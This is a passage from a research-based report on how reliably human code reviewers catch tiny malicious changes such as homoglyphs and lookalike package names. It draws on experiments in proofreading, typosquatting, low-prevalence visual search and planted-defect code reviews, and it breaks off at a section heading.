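Many software projects allow lines of 80 characters or more, longer than any that Porte tested, and code editors often pack them tightly. Reviewers risk little by enlarging the text and spacing out the lines. But Mouthaan and Vitello call their recommendations tentative, and much of the evidence comes from people reading in a second language or reading for comprehension, so a team should not rely on layout to make up for a missing check.

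### Why code reviewers may find fewer errors

Someone reviewing code for a single unannounced change will probably do worse than these proofreaders, partly because errors were so frequent in the experiments. Shafto planted one in about every 15 words, Harris and Perfetti one in every five or six lines, and Schotter and colleagues one in every third sentence. A code reviewer may read thousands of lines that contain no deliberate fault, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Harris and Perfetti expected that spreading their errors over a longer text would make readers less attentive, but left this for future research.

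The participants also knew, or could guess, that there were errors to find. Even the students reading for comprehension had a note inviting them to circle errors, and 59% of those in the analysis doubted the study's stated purpose. A code reviewer who trusts the source of a change has less reason to be suspicious.

Some differences favour the reviewer. Most participants were students or of student age, and professional programmers have more practice looking for faults. In the experiments by Shafto and by Harris and Perfetti, people with larger vocabularies found more errors, so a reviewer who knows a project's names and conventions may have an advantage. A diff that marks one changed line in an old file can also work like Shafto's bold italics, but it offers no such help with a new file.

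The most important difference may be that nobody had tried to hide the errors. Harris and Perfetti had online workers confirm that each misspelling was recognisable as one, but readers in the first group still found six of the 80 misspelt forms at rates below chance. The researchers removed these six before calculating the average of 83%. An average detection rate means little against an attacker, who can choose where to put a change and would look for places where it would be as hard to spot as those six.

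A second reviewer may add less than expected. If two people each found 81% of word errors and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 4%. But some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find, so two reviewers are likely to miss the same ones. An automatic test that runs the altered line and checks its result would probably add more protection than another reviewer, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the changed character.

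## Experiments on lookalike letters and names

The proofreading experiments measured how often people catch a wrong letter, but not how much harder it is to catch one that resembles the right letter. Other psychologists have tested this with brand names, city names and ordinary words, and security researchers have run similar studies with web addresses. A close resemblance makes errors harder to catch, mainly in names, but whether people are checking the spelling at all seems to matter more.

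### Brand names and ordinary words

For *Dissociating the Effects of Visual Similarity for Brand Names and Common Words*, 68 Spanish speakers saw 480 strings of letters, one at a time, and decided whether each was a real word or brand name. Half of the strings were correct. The other half had one wrong letter, which either resembled the original ("anazon" for "amazon") or did not ("atazon"). The strings came from ten famous brands and ten common Spanish words, all in plain Times New Roman, and participants had seen a list of the correct versions beforehand. They wrongly accepted these shares of the misspellings:

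| | Similar letter | Dissimilar letter |
|---|---|---|
| Brand names | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| Common words | 3.2% | 2.5% |

People also took about 50 milliseconds longer to reject a lookalike brand name than a dissimilar one. They wrongly rejected 5.5% of the correct brand names, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.8 for the lookalikes and 3.6 for the other misspellings. Both values use this 5.5% false alarm rate, so a general reluctance to reject names cannot explain the gap.

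The result fits instance-based theory better than a strict abstract account, on which brand names and common words should have given the same result.

These participants had an easier task than a code reviewer. Half of the items were wrong, the names were famous and fresh in their minds, and participants had nothing else to think about. The "similar" letters were also only moderately similar, rated 4.7 out of 7 on average. A reviewer who sees closer lookalikes, and has no reason to expect them, will probably miss more than 11.6%. However, participants answered in about 0.7 seconds, and a reviewer can take longer.

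### A glance or a longer look

Extra time seems to help. In *One more trip to Barcetona*, Perea, Labusch and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments, two of them with city names. City names are usually printed with a capital letter, so they vary less in appearance than ordinary words but more than logos.

In the first experiment, each string stayed on the screen until the participant answered, for up to two seconds. The 78 participants made errors on 9.8% of lookalike misspellings such as "Barcetona" and 3.8% of dissimilar ones such as "Barcesona". A few names produced most of this gap, which was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, another 78 people saw the same strings for only 200 milliseconds before a row of hash marks covered them. Error rates rose to 18.4% for lookalikes and 8.7% for the others, and this gap was statistically significant.

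Short viewing times did not produce the same effect for common words. At 200 milliseconds, 51 people made errors on 5.0% of lookalike misspellings and 5.7% of dissimilar ones. At 150 milliseconds, 42 people made errors on 13.2% and 11.9% respectively, and neither difference was reliable.

Perea and colleagues suggest that people first recognise a name roughly, then check its spelling if they have time. A normal fixation in reading lasts only a little longer than the short display, so a reviewer who gives a familiar name a single fixation may be reading under conditions closer to those of the second experiment than the first. A deliberate second look should catch some of the errors if the two glyphs differ.

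Some groups of readers also differ from the averages. In earlier studies that Perea and colleagues review, deaf readers and readers with dyslexia were sensitive to letter similarity even in common words.

All of these participants were checking spelling, whereas *Misspelled logotypes* (Rocabado, Perea and Duñabeitia, 2023) tested people who were doing something else. Twenty-nine students spent one minute in a virtual-reality gallery with instructions to count the red stars on the walls and ignore everything else. The gallery also displayed 16 familiar logos, half of which had two neighbouring letters swapped, as in "SASMUNG". After ten minutes of unrelated tasks, the students took an unexpected memory test.

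The students recognised 66.5% of the correctly spelled logos they had been near, but only 49.8% of the misspelled ones. They said they had seen the correct version of a logo in about 56% of cases when the gallery had contained only the misspelled version, and in about 21% of cases when the brand had not appeared there. Many students had apparently noticed the brand but not how its name was spelled.

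This was a test of memory, so it cannot distinguish students who never noticed a swap from those who noticed it and forgot. It also used swapped letters rather than lookalike ones. But here too, students who had looked at a logo for longer recognised it more accurately, whether or not it was misspelled.

### How researchers measure letter similarity

The experiments on brand and city names used a published table by Simpson and colleagues, in which people rated the visual similarity of pairs of letters on a seven-point scale. The similar letters in the city names averaged 4.1 and the dissimilar ones 1.3. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they don't measure how often people mistake one letter for another.

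A confusion matrix records how often people mistake one letter for another. Experimenters show people single letters under poor conditions, such as very briefly or in faint print, and ask them to name each one. The matrix has a row for each letter shown and a column for each answer. If people answer "e" 20 of the 100 times they see a "c", the cell in row c and column e contains 20%. People may mistake one letter for another more often than the reverse, which a single rating for the pair would not show. The numbers depend on the font, letter size and viewing time, so a matrix from one experiment may not apply to another screen.

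Neither method is practical for the whole of Unicode. Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019), in *ShamFinder*, wanted to compare 52,457 characters with one another, which makes about 1.4 billion pairs. They had a computer draw each character in black and white on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels and count the pixels that differed:

Δ = Σ |I₁(i, j) − I₂(i, j)|

Here I₁(i, j) and I₂(i, j) are the values (0 or 1) of the pixel in row i and column j of each drawing, and the sum covers all 1,024 pixels. If Δ is 0, the drawings are identical. Suzuki and colleagues treated pairs with a Δ of 4 or less as homoglyphs, after removing characters with very few black pixels, such as punctuation marks. The count applies only to the font they used, GNU Unifont.

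### Crowd workers' ratings of homoglyphs

Suzuki and colleagues checked whether their pixel count matched human judgement by showing pairs of characters to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers rated each pair from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing").

The first experiment paired lowercase Latin letters with possible lookalikes. It used 180 pairs, 20 at each value of Δ from 0 to 8, and ten workers supplied 900 usable ratings. Pairs that differed by four pixels had an average rating of 3.57 and a median of 4 ("confusing"), while those that differed by five had an average of 2.57 and a median of 2 ("distinct"). This is a sharp drop for a difference of one pixel in 1,024, but with only 20 pairs at each value, some of the drop may depend on which pairs the researchers sampled.

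In the second experiment, 28 workers rated 30 pairs from the Unicode Consortium's list of confusables, and the researchers compared the results with ratings of 100 pairs found by their pixel count. Both sets had a median rating of 4, but the average was above 4 for the pixel-count pairs and below 4 for the Unicode pairs. Workers often rated a few of the Unicode pairs "very distinct", so pairs on the list are not always hard to tell apart.

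To remove careless workers, the researchers discarded every answer from anyone who had called two random characters confusing or two identical drawings distinct. This is a reasonable test of attention, but it also affects the numbers, because identical pairs could never receive a rating below 3.

Even perfectly accurate ratings would not show how often a reviewer notices a homoglyph. The workers were asked to compare two characters side by side, whereas a reviewer sees only one and has to compare it with a remembered shape, usually without knowing that there is anything to compare. The workers also saw the characters without surrounding letters, which can hide a small difference or, in a familiar name, make it stand out. Nobody had to find an altered character among normal ones, so the ratings can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

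### Lookalike web addresses

Web addresses are closer to package names. Both are short strings that a computer follows exactly, and a person may have to spot one wrong character in either.

People do moderately well when their only task is to spot false addresses. In *A User Study of the Effectiveness of Typosquatting Techniques*, Spaulding, Kang and colleagues asked 34 people whether each of 200 addresses was a misspelled imitation. They answered 142 correctly on average, where guessing would have given about 100. After two rounds of instruction about the techniques, the average rose to 150. The weakest participants gained most, with the lowest score rising from 78 to 117 while the highest stayed about the same. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone took the test three times. The scores also count correct answers about genuine addresses, so they do not show how many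 imitations people missed.

Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, asked 94 Americans to name the website each web address led to. Participants correctly identified 93% of the genuine addresses and 40% of the disguised ones. Only two of the 13 kinds of disguise depended on misspellings or homoglyphs, so the 40% doesn't measure how well people spot lookalike letters. Most of the others exploited the structure of web addresses, for example by putting a familiar name in a part that doesn't determine the destination. Yet 96% of participants believed their own abilities and strategies protected them well enough, which is a reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that a name is correct.

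*Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition* (Tran, Sawaya and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey in which 2,067 internet users in Japan judged whether each of 18 web addresses was safe. The researchers compared pictures of the imitation and real addresses using a standard measure of image similarity, on which 1 means identical. They counted 16.6% of participants as able to recognise imitations that scored below 0.999, many of which had a visible accent on one letter, and 0.19% as able to recognise those that scored 0.999 or more.

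These figures are shares of participants rather than of addresses, so they are not hit rates and look lower than hit rates would. Only 14% of participants counted as able to recognise the genuine addresses, several of which were unusual, such as amazonaws.com. The survey also did not include the genuine versions of the near-identical addresses, so it cannot show whether people treated the two differently, though there should be no difference for perfect homoglyphs.

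Tran and colleagues also found that people who had studied or worked in computing were no better than others at recognising the imitations, although they understood the trick fastest once the researchers explained it. Technical experience alone may not prepare a reviewer for homoglyphs.

To protect people, browsers display suspicious addresses in a coded form that looks nothing like the original. Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, found weaknesses in every tested browser's rules for doing this, and the imitations that got through still deceived people. People also had difficulty recognising genuine addresses as harmless in *Be the Phisher* (2020), where 288 participants invented misleading addresses and rated one another's.

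### When people are busy with something else

People rarely stop work to inspect a web address, so *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) had participants play an office worker with 14 emails to deal with in 15 minutes. Three of the emails linked to false websites. Participants had to click links that seemed legitimate and report suspicious ones. The study covered 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan. The following figures are for the 1,573 Americans.

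Without help, participants followed 79% of the links with misspelled addresses. They could check an address only by hovering over the link and reading a small label, so many of them may never have looked at it. When a page displayed the address in larger, monospaced type and asked for confirmation, participants followed 58%. A third group had to highlight the part of the address that names the website, and followed 47%. When people had to type that part, they followed 17%.

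Typing the name helps because the software, rather than the reader, compares the two strings. Someone who overlooks a misspelling tends to type the correct spelling they had in mind, and the software then points out the difference. Highlighting only makes people look at the characters, which they can still misread.

People who had to do one of these tasks reported 64% of false links of all kinds, compared with 25% in the group without help. They also reported more of the genuine links, 17% compared with 9%, though the researchers did not find this difference statistically significant. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 and a criterion c of 0.3 with the tasks, compared with 0.7 and 1.0 without them. People with the software's help were therefore better at telling false links from genuine ones and also more willing to report links.

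Typing a name gave extra protection but took a median of ten seconds, and people got 19% of the genuine names wrong, often because they typed too much of the address. Lain and colleagues recommend using such tasks only occasionally, where security matters most.

### Package names and source code

No published controlled experiment appears to measure how often reviewers notice homoglyphs in source code or lookalike package names in a diff. Research on programmers has looked at other questions, such as how they decide whether to trust outside code. For *Developer Perceptions on Trusting Software*, ElKochta, Spear and colleagues interviewed seven students with industry experience about this decision. The main factors were a package's popularity, its use by people they knew, and whether they could verify its source. A programmer who mistakes a lookalike for the original may assume it has the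 original's popularity and reputation, so relying on these factors offers little protection unless the programmer looks up the exact name in the file.

Any estimate for package names must therefore be inferred from other kinds of text. Programmers nearly always see a package name spelled the same way, usually in lowercase and in a monospaced font. On the instance-based account, readers should therefore process package names like brand names, so a lookalike would be harder to reject than a similar misspelling of an ordinary word. Remembering how a name looks helps readers notice a change that alters its appearance, as with userId and userID, but makes them more likely to miss a change that barely alters it.

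The comparison with brand names is imperfect because package names have no logo and their form varies more than it may seem. *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) explains that PyPI treats my-package, my_package and my.package as the same name, whereas npm does not. Python programmers therefore have good reason to ignore a difference in separators that could matter in JavaScript. If package names vary about as much as city names do, resemblance might make a reliable difference only when reviewers read the names quickly.

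Another problem is that the brand experiment used ten names that every participant knew, while a program can have many dependencies that its reviewer has never heard of. A reviewer who doesn't know the correct spelling may find a dissimilar wrong letter just as hard to catch as a similar one.

*Beyond Typosquatting* sorted more than 1,200 documented attacks into 13 kinds of confusion and found that many relied on the meaning of a misleading name rather than its spelling.

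The typing task suggests that reviewers could check a new dependency by typing the package name they expect, or copying it from the original project's website, before they look at the diff. Software would then compare that name with the one in the code. Nobody seems to have tested this in code review. The check would not help a reviewer who remembers the wrong name, as with "sklearn", or who has no name in mind because an AI model chose the package.

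## Experiments on searching for rare targets

Errors were common in the experiments on proofreading and lookalike names, whereas a code reviewer may approve hundreds of changes without seeing a malicious one. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one. They have studied this low-prevalence effect with letters, luggage and medical scans rather than code. The size of the effect also depends on whether people learn of their mistakes, which code reviewers seldom do.

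### Two reasons to miss a rare target

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota's *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

These percentages are the share of pictures that contain a target, so the closest equivalent in code review is the share of changes that contain a malicious edit, not the share of lines that are malicious.

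Wolfe and Van Wert later explained the effect with two thresholds. One is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling something a target, which signal detection theory calls the criterion. The other is the quitting threshold, the point at which a person gives up and answers that there is no target. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. A reviewer could likewise see an odd minus sign and assume the author meant it, or stop reading closely before reaching that line.

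Demanding more evidence before reporting a target is a sensible way to reduce errors if misses and false alarms count equally. Suppose someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 inspects 1,000 pictures, ten of which contain a target. A criterion lenient enough to find 93% of the targets would also produce about 150 false alarms. A criterion strict enough to find only 70% would reduce the false alarms to about 24, but two or three more targets would be missed. The stricter criterion looks much worse if one missed target can compromise a whole system.

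Some misses may also happen because people press the "no target" button so often that they press it out of habit, even after seeing a target. Fleck and Mitroff found that the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Peltier and Becker (2017) note in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that other researchers could not replicate this. So letting code reviewers withdraw a hasty approval would probably not solve the problem.

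### Radiologists, airport screeners and very rare items

Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* summarizes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. The summary reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the session.

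The settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. The radiologists presumably knew that the session was a test, and they had no other patients during it. Still, false alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic, as one would expect if the radiologists had become more cautious about reporting cancer there. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that the rarity of cancer may cause about half of the errors in breast screening. He adds that researchers have found similar effects among newly trained airport screeners and specialists who examine cervical cells for cancer.

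Malicious one-character changes are probably much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied targets this rare using millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. The game had 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of this gap may be due to players being less familiar with the rare items.

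How well people spot a target seems to depend on how often that kind of target appears, rather than how often they find targets of any kind. A reviewer who finds ordinary bugs every day may therefore still be poor at spotting a letter from another alphabet in a variable name. Software that checks every character doesn't have this problem, because it applies the same rule however rarely it finds a match.

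### What changes when targets become rare

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest analysis of the effect so far, supports the idea that people become more cautious when targets are rare, rather than less able to recognise them. It combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target and searches in which 40% to 60% did. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, 2% to 5% of displays contained a target.

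The experiments used different tasks, so the researchers expressed every difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The criterion was 1.80 units stricter when targets were rare, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.46 to 2.14. Sensitivity was only 0.13 units lower, which was not statistically significant. A shift of 1.80 is large, but it can't be converted directly into a number of missed targets.

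The criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger. The size of the shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or between tasks with and without time limits. Experience may therefore help reviewers recognise faults without removing their tendency to let doubtful cases pass when faults are rare.

The true average shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results more readily than weak ones. Also, fewer than half of the about 140 comparisons that met the researchers' conditions had enough data to include.

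### When people don't learn what they missed

In many experiments, people learn after every search whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was 0.97 units larger in studies with this feedback than in studies without any, though the estimate is uncertain (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Feedback summaries at the end of a block of searches made no reliable difference, but all six estimates for them came from one publication.

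Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant feedback strengthens the effect by teaching people how rare the targets are, because nearly every search ends with a message that they were right to report nothing. Without these messages, people who keep answering "no target" may begin to wonder whether they would recognise one, and so become more willing to report doubtful items.

In several direct comparisons, the effect disappeared when people received no feedback. Song and Wolfe found it among people watching for road hazards only when they received feedback. Lyu and colleagues found the same among both novices and experts identifying cancerous blood cells. In a study of face matching, people missed more of the rare mismatches only when they received feedback.

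The effect of rarity can reverse when people sort single items into categories without feedback. Levari and colleagues found that as examples of a category became rarer, people widened the category to include items they would previously have left out. If the same happened in code review, reviewers who rarely see serious faults would start objecting to trivial ones. However, visual search experiments have not reliably produced this reversal.

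These results are encouraging for code review, because reviewers seldom learn which faults they missed. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect of rarity in many real searches. But the radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic had received partial feedback at best. Experiments described below also show that people find more targets when targets become more common, even without feedback. Rarity can therefore still matter without feedback, though probably less than the best-known laboratory figures suggest.

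The feedback reviewers get may also be one-sided. If they object to a harmless line, the author usually explains why it is harmless, but they may never learn that they missed a malicious one. This could lead them to object less often, although none of these experiments gave people feedback only on false alarms.

People who aren't told what they missed must also use other cues to decide when to stop searching. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) found that one such cue is how long they take to find the targets they do find (*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*). If quick finds lead people to stop sooner, a reviewer used to spotting obvious mistakes at once may spend too little time on a change that seems to have none.

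### Making targets more common

Showing people more targets can counter the effect. In 2007, Wolfe's group tested seven possible remedies, and Peltier and Becker report that only bursts of frequent targets increased detection of rare ones. Participants searched 1,000 luggage images without feedback, and 2% of these images contained a target. In between, they completed ten blocks of 40 images with feedback, and half of those images contained a target.

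*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that with these bursts, people missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity stayed about the same. Later studies of airport screeners and cell specialists found that bursts also improved sensitivity. However, the benefit of a burst fades over a few dozen searches.

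**Probe trials.** In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the extra targets through the task instead of showing them in a single burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the task also included 50 displays that always contained a T, each followed by feedback. This worked about as well as a single burst.

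Later experiments had two targets, T and O, with one appearing in 80% of the added displays and the other in 20%. The share of targets found in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6% among 32 people whose eye movements the researchers tracked, and from 68.7% to 74.4% among another 81 people. In the second group, people found 78.9% of the frequently added target, up from 70.5%, but the rise for the other target, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically significant. False alarms stayed below 2% throughout.

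People who received no feedback on the added displays still found more of the frequently added target. In another version, the added displays contained only one of the two targets, and people became no better at finding the other. Eye movements showed that people looked first at letters resembling the target they had been seeing most often, which may explain the difference.

A software team could plant harmless versions of known faults in the changes that reviewers read, then remove them before the code is used. This might make reviewers better at spotting those kinds of fault, but not necessarily others. It would also take a lot of work. In the first experiment, one display in six was artificial, and a team that planted faults at that rate would need a reliable way to remove them all.

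Airports already use a version of this method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that did not. The system's performance data are classified, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the inserted pictures.

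Chen and Howe compared double reading with catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target. In the Australian programme they modelled, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides when they disagree. The researchers wanted to know whether the second reader's time would be better spent on catch trials, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants knew about the extra images, as radiologists would have to.

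In one experiment, with letters on a noisy background, the catch trials probably increased the number of targets found, but the evidence that sensitivity improved was weak. The other experiment used fuzzy discs that resembled tumours and were easy to confuse with the background. People again found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. Only seven pairs of people did the initial double reading in each experiment, so the comparison is imprecise.

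These results may differ from those of Becker and colleagues because some targets are easier to recognise than others. Anyone who looks properly at a T will recognise it, but they can look properly at a fuzzy disc and still be unsure. In C, a single equals sign in a condition is more like the T, and added examples might help reviewers find it with little downside. An unusual but possibly correct calculation is more like the fuzzy disc, and added examples might mainly lead reviewers to raise more objections.

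### Criticism, pledges and rewards

Kunar and colleagues tested whether people would search better if they believed they were doing badly. Participants without medical training looked for artificially added tumours in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. Each condition had 20 participants. Regardless of their real performance, some participants read after each block that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%.

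Participants who were falsely criticised for missing cancers missed fewer than a group without feedback, but they also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell whether a cancer was present did not change. When the researchers added false criticism about false alarms, hoping to reduce both kinds of error, people raised more false alarms without missing significantly fewer cancers. Criticising reviewers for missed faults may therefore make them object more often without making them better at telling faulty code from sound code.

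Other ways of motivating people had mixed results. People who signed a pledge to search carefully missed fewer Ts in a letter search, and their sensitivity improved without a significant rise in false alarms. The pledge had no measurable effect on the search for tumours, perhaps because people already took that task seriously. A text that stressed the task's medical importance reduced missed tumours, also without a significant rise in false alarms. Sensitivity didn't improve significantly, so a change in criterion may explain much of the benefit.

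*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes experiments in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence.

*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from instructions affect searches differently from expectations based on experience. Telling reviewers that malicious changes are common may therefore not have the same effect as having them encounter more faults.

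### Differences between people and decline over time

Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. In an earlier study that Peltier and Becker describe, three of 40 participants found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Peltier and Becker then gave 141 students a series of short tasks. Visual memory, sustained attention, control of attention, introversion and success in searching for common targets together accounted for more than half of the variation in how well the students found rare targets.

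People who spent longer on displays without a target also did much better (a correlation of 0.79), but making everyone slow down might not help. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and people can spend the extra time waiting rather than searching.

Session length might also matter. Studies of vigilance, the ability to stay attentive for a long time, have often found that people detect fewer signals as a task goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov discuss the same decline in factory inspectors. But the decline depends on the task. Peltier and Becker's students spent 15 minutes watching for an A followed by an X, and their average score changed by only about two percentage points between the first and last quarters. Kunar and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists reading mammograms in a clinic may not show the decline.

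People can improve with practice. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) showed people 300 displays of letters twice each, in random order. People were faster and missed fewer targets the second time. When the letters were on a noisy background, people were faster the second time but no more accurate. Practice may have hidden some fatigue, but the results do not show a steady loss of accuracy over 500 to 600 searches.

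These experiments don't establish a time limit for code review. Reading unfamiliar code demands more thought than looking for a T, so fatigue could set in earlier. But reviewers can find the work interesting and usually control their own pace, which could delay fatigue.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers tend to miss different things. Suppose each finds 70% of malicious changes. If their misses are independent, they will both miss 30% × 30% = 9% of the changes, so the pair will find 91%. If they miss the same changes, the pair will still find only 70%.

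Li and colleagues used the same reasoning to test whether one person misses the same targets twice. The share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, and the lower of the two rates if misses depend entirely on the display.

When the letters were plain white on grey, the misses were almost entirely random. With letters of varying contrast on a noisy background, some misses were random, but people also missed some of the same targets both times they saw a display, especially the faint ones.

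A simple version of their model can be applied to a team of reviewers. Suppose a fixed share of malicious changes escapes everyone, and each reviewer misses the others at random. The table shows how many changes a team would find if each member found 70% alone:

| Share that escapes everyone | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 10% | 70% | 86% | 89% |
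| 20% | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the third row, for example, each reviewer misses 12.5% of the 80% that people can find, so two reviewers both miss 20% + 80% × 12.5% × 12.5%, or about 21%. A third reviewer lowers that by only about one percentage point. The 20% that no one can find includes perfect homoglyphs.

Li and colleagues tested one person looking twice, not two people, so their results cannot show which row is realistic. Evidence on pairs is mixed. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 experiments by Wolfe's group, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues also count those experiments as a failure for double reading, but they cite a later study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues count both the 2007 experiments and the later study as successes.

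A second reader also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each object to 2% of harmless lines, and they object to different ones, they will raise about 40 false alarms on a change with 1,000 harmless lines, compared with about 20 for one reviewer. The Australian screening programme limits these by asking a third reader to settle disagreements, but that reader can also overrule someone who was right.

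### How code review differs from searching a picture

Participants in most of these experiments knew what they were looking for, whereas code reviewers don't know what form a malicious change will take. Airport screening is a closer comparison, since screeners look for many kinds of object in bags whose contents they cannot predict. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that screeners often spend only about six seconds on each image. It also reviews experiments in which people looking for two targets of different colours wasted time on objects that resembled neither, and looking for any possible fault is presumably harder still.

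People can also overlook something striking if they are not looking for it. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for signs of lung cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to some of the images, and only four radiologists reported it. Similarly, a reviewer who concentrates on whether a new function gives the right answer could overlook a strange package name.

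Finding one target can make people more likely to miss another in the same image. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", though people do not always stop searching after the first find. If the same happens in code review, a reviewer who finds an ordinary bug would be less likely to notice a malicious edit elsewhere in the change. The reviewer should therefore reread the whole change after the author fixes the bug, rather than check only the correction.

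Finding a malicious change also requires understanding the code. Someone who looks straight at a T will usually recognise it, whereas a wrong variable may look normal until the reader works out what the line should do. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) describe in *Normal blindness* how people miss things directly in front of them, from typos to cyclists. They argue that these errors come from processes that normally serve people well.

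Such errors may limit how much probe trials can help code reviewers. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, the added displays reduced the share of targets that people never looked at from 17.8% to 12.5%. They did not significantly reduce the share that people looked at but failed to recognise. If most misses in code review come from failing to understand the code, planting faults may help reviewers less than the added displays helped people search for letters.

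The consequences of a false alarm also differ. At an airport, a false alarm usually leads to a hand search, and in breast screening it can lead to an unnecessary further examination. In code review, a colleague has to stop work and explain or rewrite a harmless line. If a reviewer raises too many false alarms, colleagues may stop taking the reviewer's objections seriously.

Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target in every display, so they didn't have to decide whether a target was there. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, and people often picked the real target when there was one. A reviewer could likewise name the most suspicious line in every change, though nobody appears to have tested this with code.

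The drawback is that people also pick an item to check from every harmless display. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this by asking people to decide whether the item they had picked was a target, but the low-prevalence effect returned at that step. In code review, an automatic test of the chosen line could sometimes replace this second decision.

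## Experiments on finding planted defects in code review

Researchers have also planted defects in code and counted how many reviewers found them. Most of these defects were larger than one character, and none was a homoglyph or a lookalike dependency. But one was a missing equals sign, and about half of the reviewers didn't notice it. The other experiments help explain why reviewers overlook such defects. They are often looking for something else, and sometimes they read the faulty line correctly without realising what it will do.

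### A missing equals sign

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program as they would at work. The change contained five files of 44 to 63 lines each. Two of the files had a defect, which the researchers did not tell the reviewers about.

One defect was in the code that calculates a customer's discount. According to a comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code tested whether the level was greater than 2 (`> 2`) instead of 2 or more (`>= 2`), so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other defect was a missing `break`, the statement that ends each case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the UK shipping cost and then doubled it, as if the UK were not on the list.

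Some reviewers saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the others saw them the other way round. They found the defects this often:

| Defect | In the first file | In the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing equals sign | 61% | 36% |
| Missing `break` | 52% | 43% |

The difference was statistically significant only for the equals sign. With about 50 people in each group, any of these percentages could be off by 13 or 14 points. Fregnan and colleagues report the fall from 61% to 36% as 64% lower odds. That figure sounds larger because odds are the number of reviewers who found the defect divided by the number who missed it.

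Reviewers had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. When the researchers asked afterwards, 73% said the file's position had not affected whether they found the missing equals sign.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how often reviewers catch a tiny deviation, but the task was easy in several ways. The change was about 250 lines long and had two defects. Developers commonly check boundary conditions, and a comment just above the code gave the correct rule. When an AI model writes both the code and the comment, the comment may contain the same mistake, leaving the reviewer no correct rule to check the code against. But the participants did not know the program and had no stake in it, so people reviewing their own team's code may take more care.

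Finding one defect didn't make reviewers less likely to find the other. Twenty-six people found both, about as many as expected by chance. The "satisfaction of search" that radiologists describe therefore did not appear here, at least with two defects in separate files.

### Later files and larger changes

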